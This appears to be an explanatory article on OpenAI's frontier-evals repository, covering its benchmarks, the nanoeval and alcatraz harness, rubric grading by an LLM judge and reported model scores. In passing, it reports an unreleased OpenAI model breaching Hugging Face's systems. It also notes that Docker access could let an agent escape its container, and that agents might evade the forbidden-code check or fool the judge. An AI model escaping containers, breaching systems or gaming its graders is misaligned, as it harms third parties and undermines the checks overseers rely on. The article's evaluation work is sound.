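# OpenAI's frontier-evals repository: shared code for testing what AI models can do

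## What the repository is and why OpenAI published it

frontier-evals is a public collection of code in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes tests of what advanced AI models can do. It sits on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software, and it opened in spring 2025 under another name, "preparedness". It holds three tests. In PaperBench an AI system tries to replicate recent machine-learning papers from scratch. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with real prices attached. EVMbench, the newest, covers security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money.

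OpenAI's *Frontier Evals*, the repository's introductory README file, explains its purpose in only one line, as "Code for evals measuring frontier model capabilities." ("Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.) The rest covers which installer to use, which folder to enter and where to find further instructions. In autumn 2025 the project folder had one subfolder for PaperBench, one for SWE-Lancer and one, `common`, for code they share.

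Each benchmark is an isolated project with its own instructions and its own lock file, a list of the exact version of every piece of outside software the code depends on. Someone can therefore run PaperBench without touching SWE-Lancer. A common folder holds shared code, and OpenAI warns contributors that a change there may affect several evals at once. Whether frontier-evals is infrastructure that others can share, or just the place where OpenAI puts its code, depends largely on how much the shared code does and whether people outside the company can use it.

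### The basic terms

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks and a scoring method for measuring what a model can do. A benchmark is an evaluation published under a name so that people can compare models on it.

Many older benchmarks work like school exams, where each question has one answer that is checked against a key. The tests in frontier-evals are longer tasks for an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line, until it stops or time runs out. On PaperBench, an agent reads a paper, writes code, runs it, and tries again when it hits an error. Because the model produces only text, a program called the scaffold has to pass its commands to a computer, return the output and prompt it to continue.

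A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold. MLE-bench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, uses 75 machine-learning contests from the competition site Kaggle. Ecosyste.ms' *MLE-bench*, a record in an index of open-source software, lists OpenAI's results. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.6% of the contests with the AIDE scaffold, 5.1% with OpenHands and 1.3% with MLAB. Anyone who wants to check a score therefore needs to know which scaffold produced it.

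The harness is the software that hands out tasks, starts the agent, collects the results and grades them. The agent usually works inside a container, an isolated environment that keeps its code apart from the host machine. A container gives every attempt the same clean starting point and limits the damage when an agent runs code that no person has checked. But isolation can fail. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's response included stronger isolation for research systems that execute model-written code (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

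### The Preparedness Framework

The repository's first name came from OpenAI's preparedness work, which is guided by a written policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, and the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. Under this policy, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical.

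Tests of research and coding are relevant to self-improvement. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, shown by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

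OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. It becomes visible only after the change it indicates has been under way for months. An earlier warning has to come from measuring how much of a research engineer's work models can complete, such as replicating a paper. Paid software jobs are less similar to that work, but a useful engineering assistant would need to be able to do them.

OpenAI also wants automated tests because it now releases models more often than it used to, sometimes without a major new training run, and expert review cannot keep pace. The framework includes "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. It also includes slower "deep dives", in which experts check that the automated tests measure the right things. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence and makes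 a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI treats any one measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better scaffold might later improve the result.

PaperBench came out thirteen days before OpenAI changed this policy. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) offered the benchmark as a measure of "model autonomy", a category in the 2023 framework. The change split that category up. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate moved to a list of Research Categories, where OpenAI considers its threat models not yet mature enough. PaperBench remained relevant because a test of replicating AI research clearly belongs under self-improvement. Starace and colleagues had also proposed it for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is some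 evidence that they meant it for use beyond OpenAI.

EVMbench falls under cybersecurity. Nothing in the repository covers biology or chemistry, so running all its benchmarks would still leave one of the three Tracked Categories untested.

The framework is due to change again. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity.

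### From "preparedness" to "frontier-evals"

The oldest code predates the frontier-evals repository. OpenAI created a separate repository, SWELancer-Benchmark, on 18 February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-Lancer*. Its instructions included installing nanoeval and alcatraz, the tools that would later run PaperBench as well.

OpenAI created openai/preparedness on 28 March 2025, with the description "Releases from OpenAI Preparedness". Ecosyste.ms records a push of code on 2 April, the day OpenAI announced PaperBench. In an early README, OpenAI promised two more benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and MLE-bench, and SourcePulse's third-party summary, *frontier-evals*, still mentions this plan. SWE-Lancer had its own folder beside PaperBench by autumn 2025, but the exact date of the merger is unclear. In an Ecosyste.ms entry from early April 2025, the last recorded push to the old SWE-Lancer repository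 came one day after the PaperBench release.

OpenAI had not moved MLE-bench into frontier-evals by autumn 2025, when the repository's layout had no folder for it. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) introduced the benchmark on 10 October 2024, two days after the company created openai/mle-bench to hold the code. OpenAI was still updating that repository on 14 April 2025, 17 days after it created frontier-evals, and the README there does not mention a move. There is no sign that the code ever left openai/mle-bench, so readers can find it there, despite what SourcePulse's summary suggests. It is a little odd that OpenAI did not merge the two, since eight of MLE-bench's twelve authors also worked on PaperBench, and the company does not seem to have explained why.

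OpenAI does not seem to have announced the new name either. The earliest dated use of "frontier-evals" is by an outside developer with the username refcell. Rust Digger's *nanoeval*, an entry in a catalogue of packages for the Rust programming language, shows that refcell published a Rust version of OpenAI's nanoeval on 29 September 2025 and credited "openai frontier-evals" as the model for it. OpenAI therefore renamed the repository at some point in the six months before that.

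The repository may be named after a group at OpenAI, but this is only a guess. Summify's *Frontier Evals team*, an index entry for a video interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, suggests that OpenAI has a group called Frontier Evals and that both are members. Glaese also co-wrote PaperBench. The entry is thin evidence, and it doesn't mention the repository.

The repository had its new name at least ten months before OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, so the reported disbanding does not explain the change. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies having done so.

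EVMbench followed on 18 February 2026, exactly a year after SWE-Lancer's first repository. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm.

### The licence and the reasons for publishing

Ecosyste.ms lists the repository under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. SourcePulse reports that the repository specifies no licence. The most likely explanation is that SourcePulse's summary draws only on the README, while Ecosyste.ms takes the licence from GitHub's record of the project. MLE-bench, which is hosted separately, has a licence that Ecosyste.ms classes only as "other", so the MIT terms may not cover it.

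OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing the repository are brief and mostly about research. In the announcement of PaperBench, Starace and colleagues wrote that they were releasing the code to help future research into the AI engineering capabilities of agents. In the paper, they add that agents able to replicate research on their own could speed up machine learning, which they call exciting but think needs careful study if development is to stay safe. They therefore suggest that several labs use the benchmark to monitor this ability under their safety policies.

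OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing EVMbench. In *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it said it was releasing the tasks and tools to support research on measuring and managing AI's growing abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also made a general commitment to share new benchmarks in support of safety work across the field in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published two weeks after PaperBench. That commitment does not extend to maintaining the benchmarks.

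Another possible motive is to let outsiders check the scores OpenAI reports for its own models, though the frontier-evals README doesn't say so. OpenAI did give that reason for an older project, *simple-evals*, explaining that it was opening the code to be transparent about the accuracy figures it publishes with new models. There is reason to doubt that the same motive applies to frontier-evals, because OpenAI kept back some of what a full check would need. Starace and colleagues maintain a held-out set of PaperBench material for internal use. The SWE-Lancer team warned in its first README that the published results came from an internal scaffold, and that the public agent and harness might not match it exactly.

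Keeping some test material private is sensible because public material can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and may then inflate the model's later scores. That reason does not apply to withholding an internal scaffold, about which the SWE-Lancer team wrote only that it had aimed to release as much as possible.

OpenAI has two earlier collections of tests, evals and simple-evals. It describes evals as a comprehensive collection of a large number of tests. The simple-evals library is light and consists mostly of question-and-answer tests, and OpenAI stopped updating it for new models in July 2025. The frontier-evals repository has far fewer tests than evals, and each is a long job for an agent with tools, which makes it much more expensive to run than the question-and-answer tests in simple-evals.

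Starace and colleagues say they released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, to make the benchmark more widely accessible. It removes the need for costly graphics processors and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. The SWE-Lancer team invited anyone to submit issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), whereas OpenAI accepts no new evals in simple-evals.

When frontier-evals was about a year old, SourcePulse counted 1,205 stars, which are GitHub's form of bookmark, and five pull requests in the preceding thirty days. The old SWE-Lancer repository had collected 1,317 stars in its first seven weeks. The comparison is weak evidence of the public response, because stars measure attention rather than use, and SWE-Lancer's paper had a million dollars in its title, which may have attracted extra attention.

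## How the shared tools run an evaluation

PaperBench and SWE-Lancer share three main packages, all in the programming language Python. nanoeval hands out tasks and collects results, alcatraz runs code inside containers, and nanoeval_alcatraz connects the two. (EVMbench has a separate harness in another language, Rust, with which OpenAI deploys smart contracts and replays an agent's transactions.)

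The benchmarks use these packages as what OpenAI calls "editable dependencies", which Python reads straight from the disk. The benchmarks' lock files therefore do not fix the packages' contents, and two people with identical lock files could run different versions of the harness if they downloaded the repository on different days. To repeat a run exactly, someone also needs to know the commit, the saved state of the whole repository at one moment.

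### The four objects in nanoeval

OpenAI's nanoeval README of 26 February 2025 describes the package as part of the company's own infrastructure for Preparedness evaluations. The design has four main objects:

- A Task is a single piece of work that can receive a score, such as one exam question or one paper to replicate.
- A Solver is a strategy for getting from a task to a result, usually by calling a model. On a multiple-choice question, one solver might show the model a few worked examples first, while another might read off the probability the model gives to each option.
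- An Eval lists the tasks, typically passes each one to a solver, and records the results.
- An EvalSpec combines an Eval with the settings for running it, such as how many tasks to run at once.

The solver is separate from the tasks, so a researcher can run different solvers on the same tasks and see how much of a score is due to the solver.

OpenAI recommends starting a new evaluation by copying a short example, `gpqa_simple.py`, and changing it. The new evaluation has to define four functions, including `get_name()`, which only supplies a label. Suppose the evaluation has four multiple-choice questions. `get_tasks()` returns four tasks, each with a question, its options and the correct letter. nanoeval then calls `evaluate()` once for each task, where the solver sends the question to the model and the code checks the reply against the correct letter. After all four tasks finish, `get_summary()`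 calculates overall figures from the results, such as 75% accuracy for three right answers.

OpenAI supplies a ready-made class for multiple-choice tests, and developers who need something more unusual can build on the general Eval class. An agent benchmark follows the same sequence, but each task takes far longer. In PaperBench, a task includes the agent's attempt, a fresh run of its code and the grading.

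### Running many tasks at once

nanoeval keeps the state of every task in a database on disk. Workers called executors check the database for waiting tasks and run them. By default the executor runs inside the main program. For large runs nanoeval can start a pool of separate executor processes, which OpenAI recommends for the highest performance, although the setting that turns it on has "experimental" in its name.

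The database also lets a run resume after a crash. Finished rollouts are kept, but any still in progress restart from the beginning. This loses almost no work on a multiple-choice question, but a PaperBench attempt can last twelve hours, so a crash near the end can waste nearly all of that time and the model calls made during it.

OpenAI reports testing nanoeval with up to about 5,000 rollouts at once and thinks it could probably handle more. It doesn't specify what those rollouts were doing, which greatly affects how much hardware they need. A program that asks a model a question spends most of its time waiting for the reply, so one machine can handle thousands of questions at once. Running 5,000 agents, each with its own container, would need a large cluster.

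Each executor handles many tasks by switching to another whenever one has to wait. This works only if the waiting code gives up control. If an author uses an ordinary blocking call to a language model or a website, every other task in that executor stops, sometimes for dozens of seconds. OpenAI describes this as a common mistake. When it happens, nanoeval prints a warning and saves a record of the code that was running so the author can find the line responsible. A small built-in monitor shows each task's progress, which helps with runs that hang.

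If someone interrupts the main program, the executors may keep running in the background. OpenAI's quick fix is a command that kills every process whose command line contains a certain phrase, which could also end unrelated Python programs that the same person is running.

### Giving the agent a computer

An agent controls the machine it works on through an object called ComputerInterface. OpenAI explains this object in the SWE-Lancer instructions, which are reproduced in *SWELancer-Benchmark*, a copy of the repository by an outside company, Morph Labs. The interface has five operations. Two run a shell command, and one of these raises an error if the command fails. The other three upload a file, download a file, and clean up at the end.

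alcatraz provides the machine in the form of a container, and nanoeval_alcatraz translates the five operations into actions on it. The agent's code doesn't need to know where the machine is, so a company with its own cluster can write a different ComputerInterface and leave the rest of the benchmark mostly unchanged.

Anyone who wants to run SWE-Lancer at scale has to supply their own computing infrastructure, because OpenAI's public code does not include it. OpenAI offers the alcatraz version as an example to follow and lists good practices for running agents safely: isolating tasks from one another, controlling network access, limiting resources and cleaning up afterwards.

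A container's safety also depends on its settings. In PaperBench, OpenAI lets agents build and start their own containers to help them test their work. According to the Inspect Evals documentation for PaperBench, OpenAI does this by giving the agent access to the control channel of Docker, the program that runs containers on the host machine. (Inspect Evals is a separate library of evaluations whose developers have been adapting PaperBench.) An agent could use the same channel to send commands to the host's Docker and escape from its container. The developers acknowledge that OpenAI may have had another layer of defence, but they say typical users don't, and their version doesn't let agents start containers this way.

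### Setup trouble

OpenAI warned in February 2025 that nanoeval was pre-release software and might have breaking changes. It advised users to pin their installation to one commit. According to SourcePulse's summary of an early README, nanoeval required Python 3.11; version 3.12 was untested, and version 3.13 was known to break chz, the OpenAI library that nanoeval uses for its settings.

Ten days after SWE-Lancer came out, ShaneTian (2025) described trying to run it in a GitHub post, *Has Anyone Successfully Run the SWE-Lancer Benchmark?* ShaneTian reported installing the three packages and building the container image without difficulty on a 96-core server, but four of the first eleven tasks raised errors. The other seven ran, taking 20 minutes to an hour each. GPT-4o failed all seven, and ShaneTian couldn't tell whether the setup was the cause.

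The seven failures alone are weak evidence of a faulty setup. GPT-4o solved only 8% of the coding tasks in OpenAI's own results, and at that rate a working setup would produce seven failures in a row more than half the time. The four errors are better evidence, though ShaneTian didn't post the error messages.

Other users replied. BoxiYu had failed to build a container image on a machine with an Arm processor, but had got two examples to run and shared a prebuilt image for Intel-type processors. Another user had a different error and no solution. Nobody identified as an OpenAI employee had replied by 4 March, four days after the question. One thread is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its users, and SourcePulse later put the typical response time for frontier-evals at one day. In early April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *openai/SWELancer-Benchmark* listed 24 open issues and 116 forks, which are copies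 people make to change the code.

### Who else runs the tools

One of those copies, made by the cloud computing company Morph Labs, is the clearest case of an outside organisation running nanoeval itself. Morph Labs kept all three shared packages and added an option to run the tasks on its own machines. This option saves a snapshot of each task once the container is ready, and later runs start from that snapshot. In an advertisement for its product, the company claims that starting from an existing snapshot cuts the setup time for a coding task from about 550 seconds to about 10. The copy suggests that a company can run the benchmark on different machines without rewriting the harness. But Morph Labs used nanoeval because it came with SWE-Lancer, rather than choosing it for a new benchmark.

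An outside project called ARI reuses PaperBench's agent and LLM judge on research clusters, either through a job scheduler or directly on the host machine. *PaperBench troubleshooting* lists past faults in ARI that show how closely the pieces depend on one another. OpenAI's container image includes a command called `apply_patch`, which some models tend to use to edit files. ARI's host setup lacked the command, so the edits failed and agents wasted some of their limited tool calls. Another fault occurred when the agent saved its work one folder deeper than ARI expected. ARI moved the main script up but not the files it needed, so every graded item that depended on running the code scored zero. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have blamed the model for these faults, both of which ARI's developers have since fixed.

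Two other apparent adopters have close ties to the repository. Paradigm's *evmbench*, a web interface where people can upload smart contracts for an agent to inspect, includes a fixed copy of frontier-evals "for reference". It runs jobs on Paradigm's own database, queue and workers, and Paradigm helped create the EVMbench benchmark.

The other is the Rust version of nanoeval. It was written by refcell, the engineer Andreas Bigger, who lists the EVMbench paper among his own publications. The library also looks like an early experiment. Rust Digger lists only one release, version 0.0.1, but the installation instructions specify version 0.1.

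No outside team appears to have built a new benchmark on nanoeval. Companies may use it privately, but in public, people have mostly moved OpenAI's benchmarks to other tools.

### Inspect and the two ports

The main alternative to nanoeval is *Inspect*, an open framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It has much the same structure, with a dataset that holds the questions, solvers that produce the answers and scorers that grade them. The word "task" can confuse people who switch between the two, since it means the whole evaluation in Inspect and a single item in nanoeval. Inspect also comes with much more for outsiders, including a tutorial, a log viewer, support for many companies' models and a way to plug in agents from other frameworks.

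OpenAI's PaperBench runs on nanoeval, but OpenAI adapted the benchmark's basic agent from one in Inspect, the British framework.

Code has also moved the other way, through Inspect Evals. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the library's maintainer and the institute as a contributor. The library includes versions of SWE-Lancer and PaperBench, neither of which uses nanoeval.

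The SWE-Lancer version works, with some problems. Its developers warn in the Inspect Evals documentation for SWE-Lancer that leftover processes can gradually fill the computer's memory during coding tasks. They also removed three faulty tasks, which leaves 460. Users download a prebuilt container image for each task, so they don't have to build one, the step that failed on BoxiYu's Arm machine.

It is unclear whether this version gives the same scores as OpenAI's, because the developers have published only partial runs. GPT-4o solved 1 of 19 coding tasks (5.3%), compared with 8% in OpenAI's results. On manager tasks, where the model picks the best of several proposals, it scored 46% on 100 tasks, compared with 37% on 265 in OpenAI's results. Chance could explain both gaps because the samples are so small. The coding result is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 26%.

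The PaperBench version is a work in progress, according to its developers, and the latest change they list dates from 18 December 2025. They took the instructions to the agent from frontier-evals but replaced OpenAI's agent with a standard Inspect agent because it is simpler to maintain. OpenAI's agent gets a reminder of the time every five steps, and time lost to failed model calls doesn't count against its limit. The Inspect version has neither feature. By default it also stops after six hours or 100 messages, while OpenAI's experiments allowed twelve hours. Because of these differences, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

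Some groups outside OpenAI run new agent benchmarks in another shared harness, Harbor. The maintainers of Inspect Evals direct users to a package that runs Harbor's tasks inside Inspect, including the coding benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests whether agents can reuse neuroscience data, ran all its agent trials in Harbor and published the exact harness version for each trial. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote its own tool, *olmo-eval*. Ai2 says that adding a benchmark to most evaluation setups is a sizeable project, but that in *olmo-eval* a benchmark's author only has to define the task.

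## How PaperBench grades the replication of research

After a PaperBench agent writes its code, a fresh machine runs it. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work) then checks the outcome against a long list of requirements. The judge is the least certain part of the grading, because there is no answer key for questions such as whether code correctly implements a paper's method.

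Starace and colleagues took 20 papers that the organisers of ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference, had chosen to highlight as Spotlight or Oral presentations. The papers span 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and robustness. A human expert usually needs at least several days to replicate one.

### Writing the code and running it

The agent receives the paper, instructions and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clarify vague points and OpenAI marks some parts as out of scope. In Starace and colleagues' experiments, the agent had up to 12 hours, one A10 graphics processor, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, which some replications might need. It never sees the list of requirements, so it has to work out from the paper what to replicate.

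The agent may search the web, but it may not use the paper's original code or anyone else's replication. After the runs, OpenAI searched the logs for forbidden addresses, reviewed the matches by hand and scored 10 of its 646 runs as zero. This check wouldn't catch an agent that found the same code at an address OpenAI hadn't listed, or that remembered the code from training.

At the end, the agent hands in a folder of code with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that must run everything. OpenAI copies the folder to a new machine and runs the script there, so that the judge can tell new results from numbers the agent had already saved in a file. OpenAI allowed 12 hours for this stage as well, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. That is very little time for the experiments in a machine-learning paper, which suggests that most attempts covered only a small part of them.

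### The rubric and its arithmetic

Each paper has a rubric, a weighted tree of requirements that OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors. The top requirement is a broad goal, such as reproducing the core contributions. Each goal splits into smaller ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these smallest requirements, called leaves. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

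There are three types of leaf. The examples here seem to come from a paper about predicting which examples a language model will forget:

- **Code development:** the source code appears to implement something correctly, such as generating a model's predictions on a test set. The judge reads the source code and `reproduce.sh`.
- **Execution:** the code ran, for instance by evaluating a method on every model and dataset and recording the scores. The judge also reads the log from the fresh run.
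- **Result match:** the results agree with the paper, for example that removing one term from the method lowers its average score. The judge reads the script, the log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code.

Result leaves alone would in principle be enough to grade a replication, since replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

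A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the weight and score of child *i*. The calculation starts at the leaves and works up the tree, and the score at the top is the result for the paper.

Suppose a rubric has two branches. Branch A has weight 2 and three leaves: a code leaf that the agent passes (weight 1), an execution leaf that it fails (weight 1) and another code leaf that it passes (weight 2). Branch A scores (1×1 + 1×0 + 2×1) / 4 = 0.75. Branch B has weight 1 and a single result leaf, which the agent fails, so the branch scores 0. The total score is (2×0.75 + 1×0) / 3 = 0.5.

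The agent in this example scores 50% without reproducing any results. The weights don't prevent this, because they reflect how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet. So a PaperBench score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent replicated half of the papers, or half of the findings in each.

The benchmark's headline score is the plain average over the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues concede that 20 is a small number but point out that the agents face thousands of requirements. That helps only partly, because requirements for the same paper often fail together. An agent that forgets to include `reproduce.sh`, for example, fails every execution and result leaf for that paper. For comparing two models, the effective sample size is probably much closer to 20 papers than to 8,316 requirements.

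### Code-Dev and the cost of a run

PaperBench Code-Dev is the cheaper variant, which skips the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. In the example above, the agent passed both of Branch A's code leaves and Branch B has none, so the same work would score 100% instead of 50%.

Real scores also rise, but by less. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's performance on the two versions, so Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores. They describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of how a model would do on the full test.

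Code-Dev's attraction is that it costs less than the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper by o1 cost $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading at $66 per paper adds $1,320. Three attempts at each paper, as in their main experiments, would cost about $28,000, excluding graphics processors. For one attempt at each paper in Code-Dev, they expected model use to cost about $4,000, assuming attempts would take half as long. Grading costs only $10 per paper. These are early-2025 prices.

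An outside study of executable knowledge graphs, which link ideas from papers to runnable code, cut the test down further by using a small subset of Code-Dev and stopping each attempt after an hour. Its scores are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's. The time limit may matter less than it seems, at least for models of o1's generation, because o1 made most of its progress on the full benchmark in the first hour.

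### How far to trust the judge

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI uses its o3-mini model as the judge. The judge grades one leaf of the rubric at a time, using the paper, the rubric and the submission. Many submissions are too long for it to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. An agent could therefore lose marks for good work if the judge ranks the file containing it too low.

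To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval from partial replications of five papers, which they wrote from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code. People graded each replication leaf by leaf. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge passes work that the human graders failed or fails work that they passed. A judge built on the larger o1 model scored 0.84, but it cost $830 per paper, and the gain was hardly worth the extra money.

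The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one leaf in six. Many of these errors will cancel out in a weighted average of hundreds of leaves, but errors in the same direction won't. If the judge overrates code that looks tidy, for example, every agent that writes tidy code will score too high. Five papers are too few to rule out such a bias, and Starace and colleagues want to see tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

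*SA-Bench* (2026), which also covers paper replication, gives some idea of how much a better model would help. Its judge is the much newer GPT-5.5. The benchmark's developers checked 200 of the judge's scores by hand and agreed with about 87%. This isn't directly comparable with JudgeEval, because the SA-Bench judge chooses among five grades, which makes exact agreement harder. But the reviewers were checking scores the judge had already given, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Most disagreements were over whether the core of a method was missing or merely incomplete. A stronger model may not help much there, since people could reasonably disagree too.

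A judge can also give the same work different grades each time it grades it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of a single setup on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because of the agent and partly because the judge writes new grading criteria each time. PaperBench's rubrics are fixed, which removes one source of this noise, and its published standard errors are all below one percentage point. But those standard errors reflect chance differences between attempts, not mistakes the judge makes every time.

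### The 2025 results

Starace and colleagues tested six models with a basic agent, which can stop at any time. They then tested three of the models with a second agent, which must keep going until time runs out and has prompts that encourage it to work in small steps. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Basic agent | Agent that cannot stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
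| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

With the basic agent, every model except Claude often stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. Forcing the agents to continue nearly doubled o1's score and moved it from well behind Claude to well ahead, so the ranking of the two best models depended on the scaffold. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models.

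Eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning attempted four of the papers. On three of these, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The humans overtook o1 only after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it uses the best of three human attempts at each paper but apparently an average of o1's. The humans could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so their scores don't measure unaided human ability.

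### PaperBench and MLE-bench in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the report that OpenAI publishes with a new model, including its safety and capability test results. The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini included the full PaperBench as one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 23% and o3 18%. OpenAI reported only runs without web browsing, because information about the papers is online. It did not explain why o3 scored lower than the older o1.

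By December 2025, OpenAI had switched to a subset called PaperBench-10. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the subset as ten papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model, though the scores appear only in a chart. This appears to be OpenAI's newest published PaperBench result. Scores on the subset aren't comparable with scores on all 20 papers, since papers with little data may be easier or harder than the rest.

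The same card includes MLE-bench-30, a subset of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle contests. OpenAI picked 30 varied contests from among those with less data and shorter running times. For each contest, the agent gets instructions, data and a machine with a graphics processor, and usually has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. In one contest, the agent has to identify chemicals from rotated pictures of their molecules. A program, rather than an LLM judge, scores the predictions and works out whether they would have earned a medal in the original contest. The main result is the percentage of contests in which the agent wins at least bronze.

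OpenAI's latest cards include neither subset. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, no longer includes PaperBench among its self-improvement tests, though it still includes MLE-bench. Its summary of those tests still refers to the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so OpenAI may have copied the text from that model's card. If so, OpenAI probably dropped PaperBench before the GPT-5.5 card.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new set of self-improvement tests, which OpenAI said were closer to the realistic, complete tasks newer models can attempt. OpenAI said that one of the old tests had become too easy and that another contained problems no one could solve under the test conditions. Neither was PaperBench, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped that benchmark. OpenAI kept MLE-bench in a revised form, MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems,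 some of them from 2025 and 2026. It now ranks each solution against a set of strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power, instead of awarding medals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same set. Most of the new tests produce a measurement, such as how much faster an agent can make a small language model train, so they depend less on a judge's opinion than PaperBench does. But people outside the company can't run two of them, which use OpenAI's own hardware or internal research bugs. The card also includes a replication test, in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had agents try to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra with fewer refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

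### What outside researchers have built since

*PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), by Wu, Tu and colleagues at Peking University and the company UniPat AI, extends PaperBench's approach to 12 research areas outside mainstream machine learning, such as antennas, computational chemistry and robotics. Each of its 93 tasks covers one important claim from a paper, and the agent has to use the field's specialist software. As in PaperBench, a clean machine reruns the agent's code and a judge applies a hidden rubric. But the judge gives credit only for evidence that the rerun produces, so code that looks right but never runs earns no credit.

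Wu and colleagues also report how often an agent fully reproduces a task, which they define as scoring above 90%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%. Another 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any of the ten combinations of model and scaffold. The agents were much better at building and running the experiments than at getting results that supported the paper's claim. PaperBench's headline average doesn't show how many papers an agent came close to replicating in full, so a count of those papers would be a useful addition.

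In PaperBenchX, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the work, with automatic checks where the answer was clear-cut. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by less than one percentage point, which is too small a lead to mean much when the judge and the winner come from the same company.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) covers astrophysics, and ten researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work. On a five-point scale, they rated all three models higher for understanding the task than for carrying it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.26 for understanding and 3.39 for execution. These ratings fit the pattern in PaperBenchX, and they come from experts rather than an LLM judge. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers.

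All of these benchmarks target known findings, a limitation that *NatureBench* (2026) points out in PaperBench and similar benchmarks. An agent that replicates a paper already knows which idea worked, so a high score is evidence of engineering skill and persistence but much weaker evidence that the agent could choose a promising idea itself. That ability matters for OpenAI's question of when AI could take over AI research.

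### Old papers and a hidden test set

PaperBench is hard for outsiders to extend. Each rubric took several weeks, and Starace and colleagues had trouble training others to write good ones. Wu and colleagues needed only about ten hours of expert work per task, but their tasks are far smaller, with a median of 38 requirements each.

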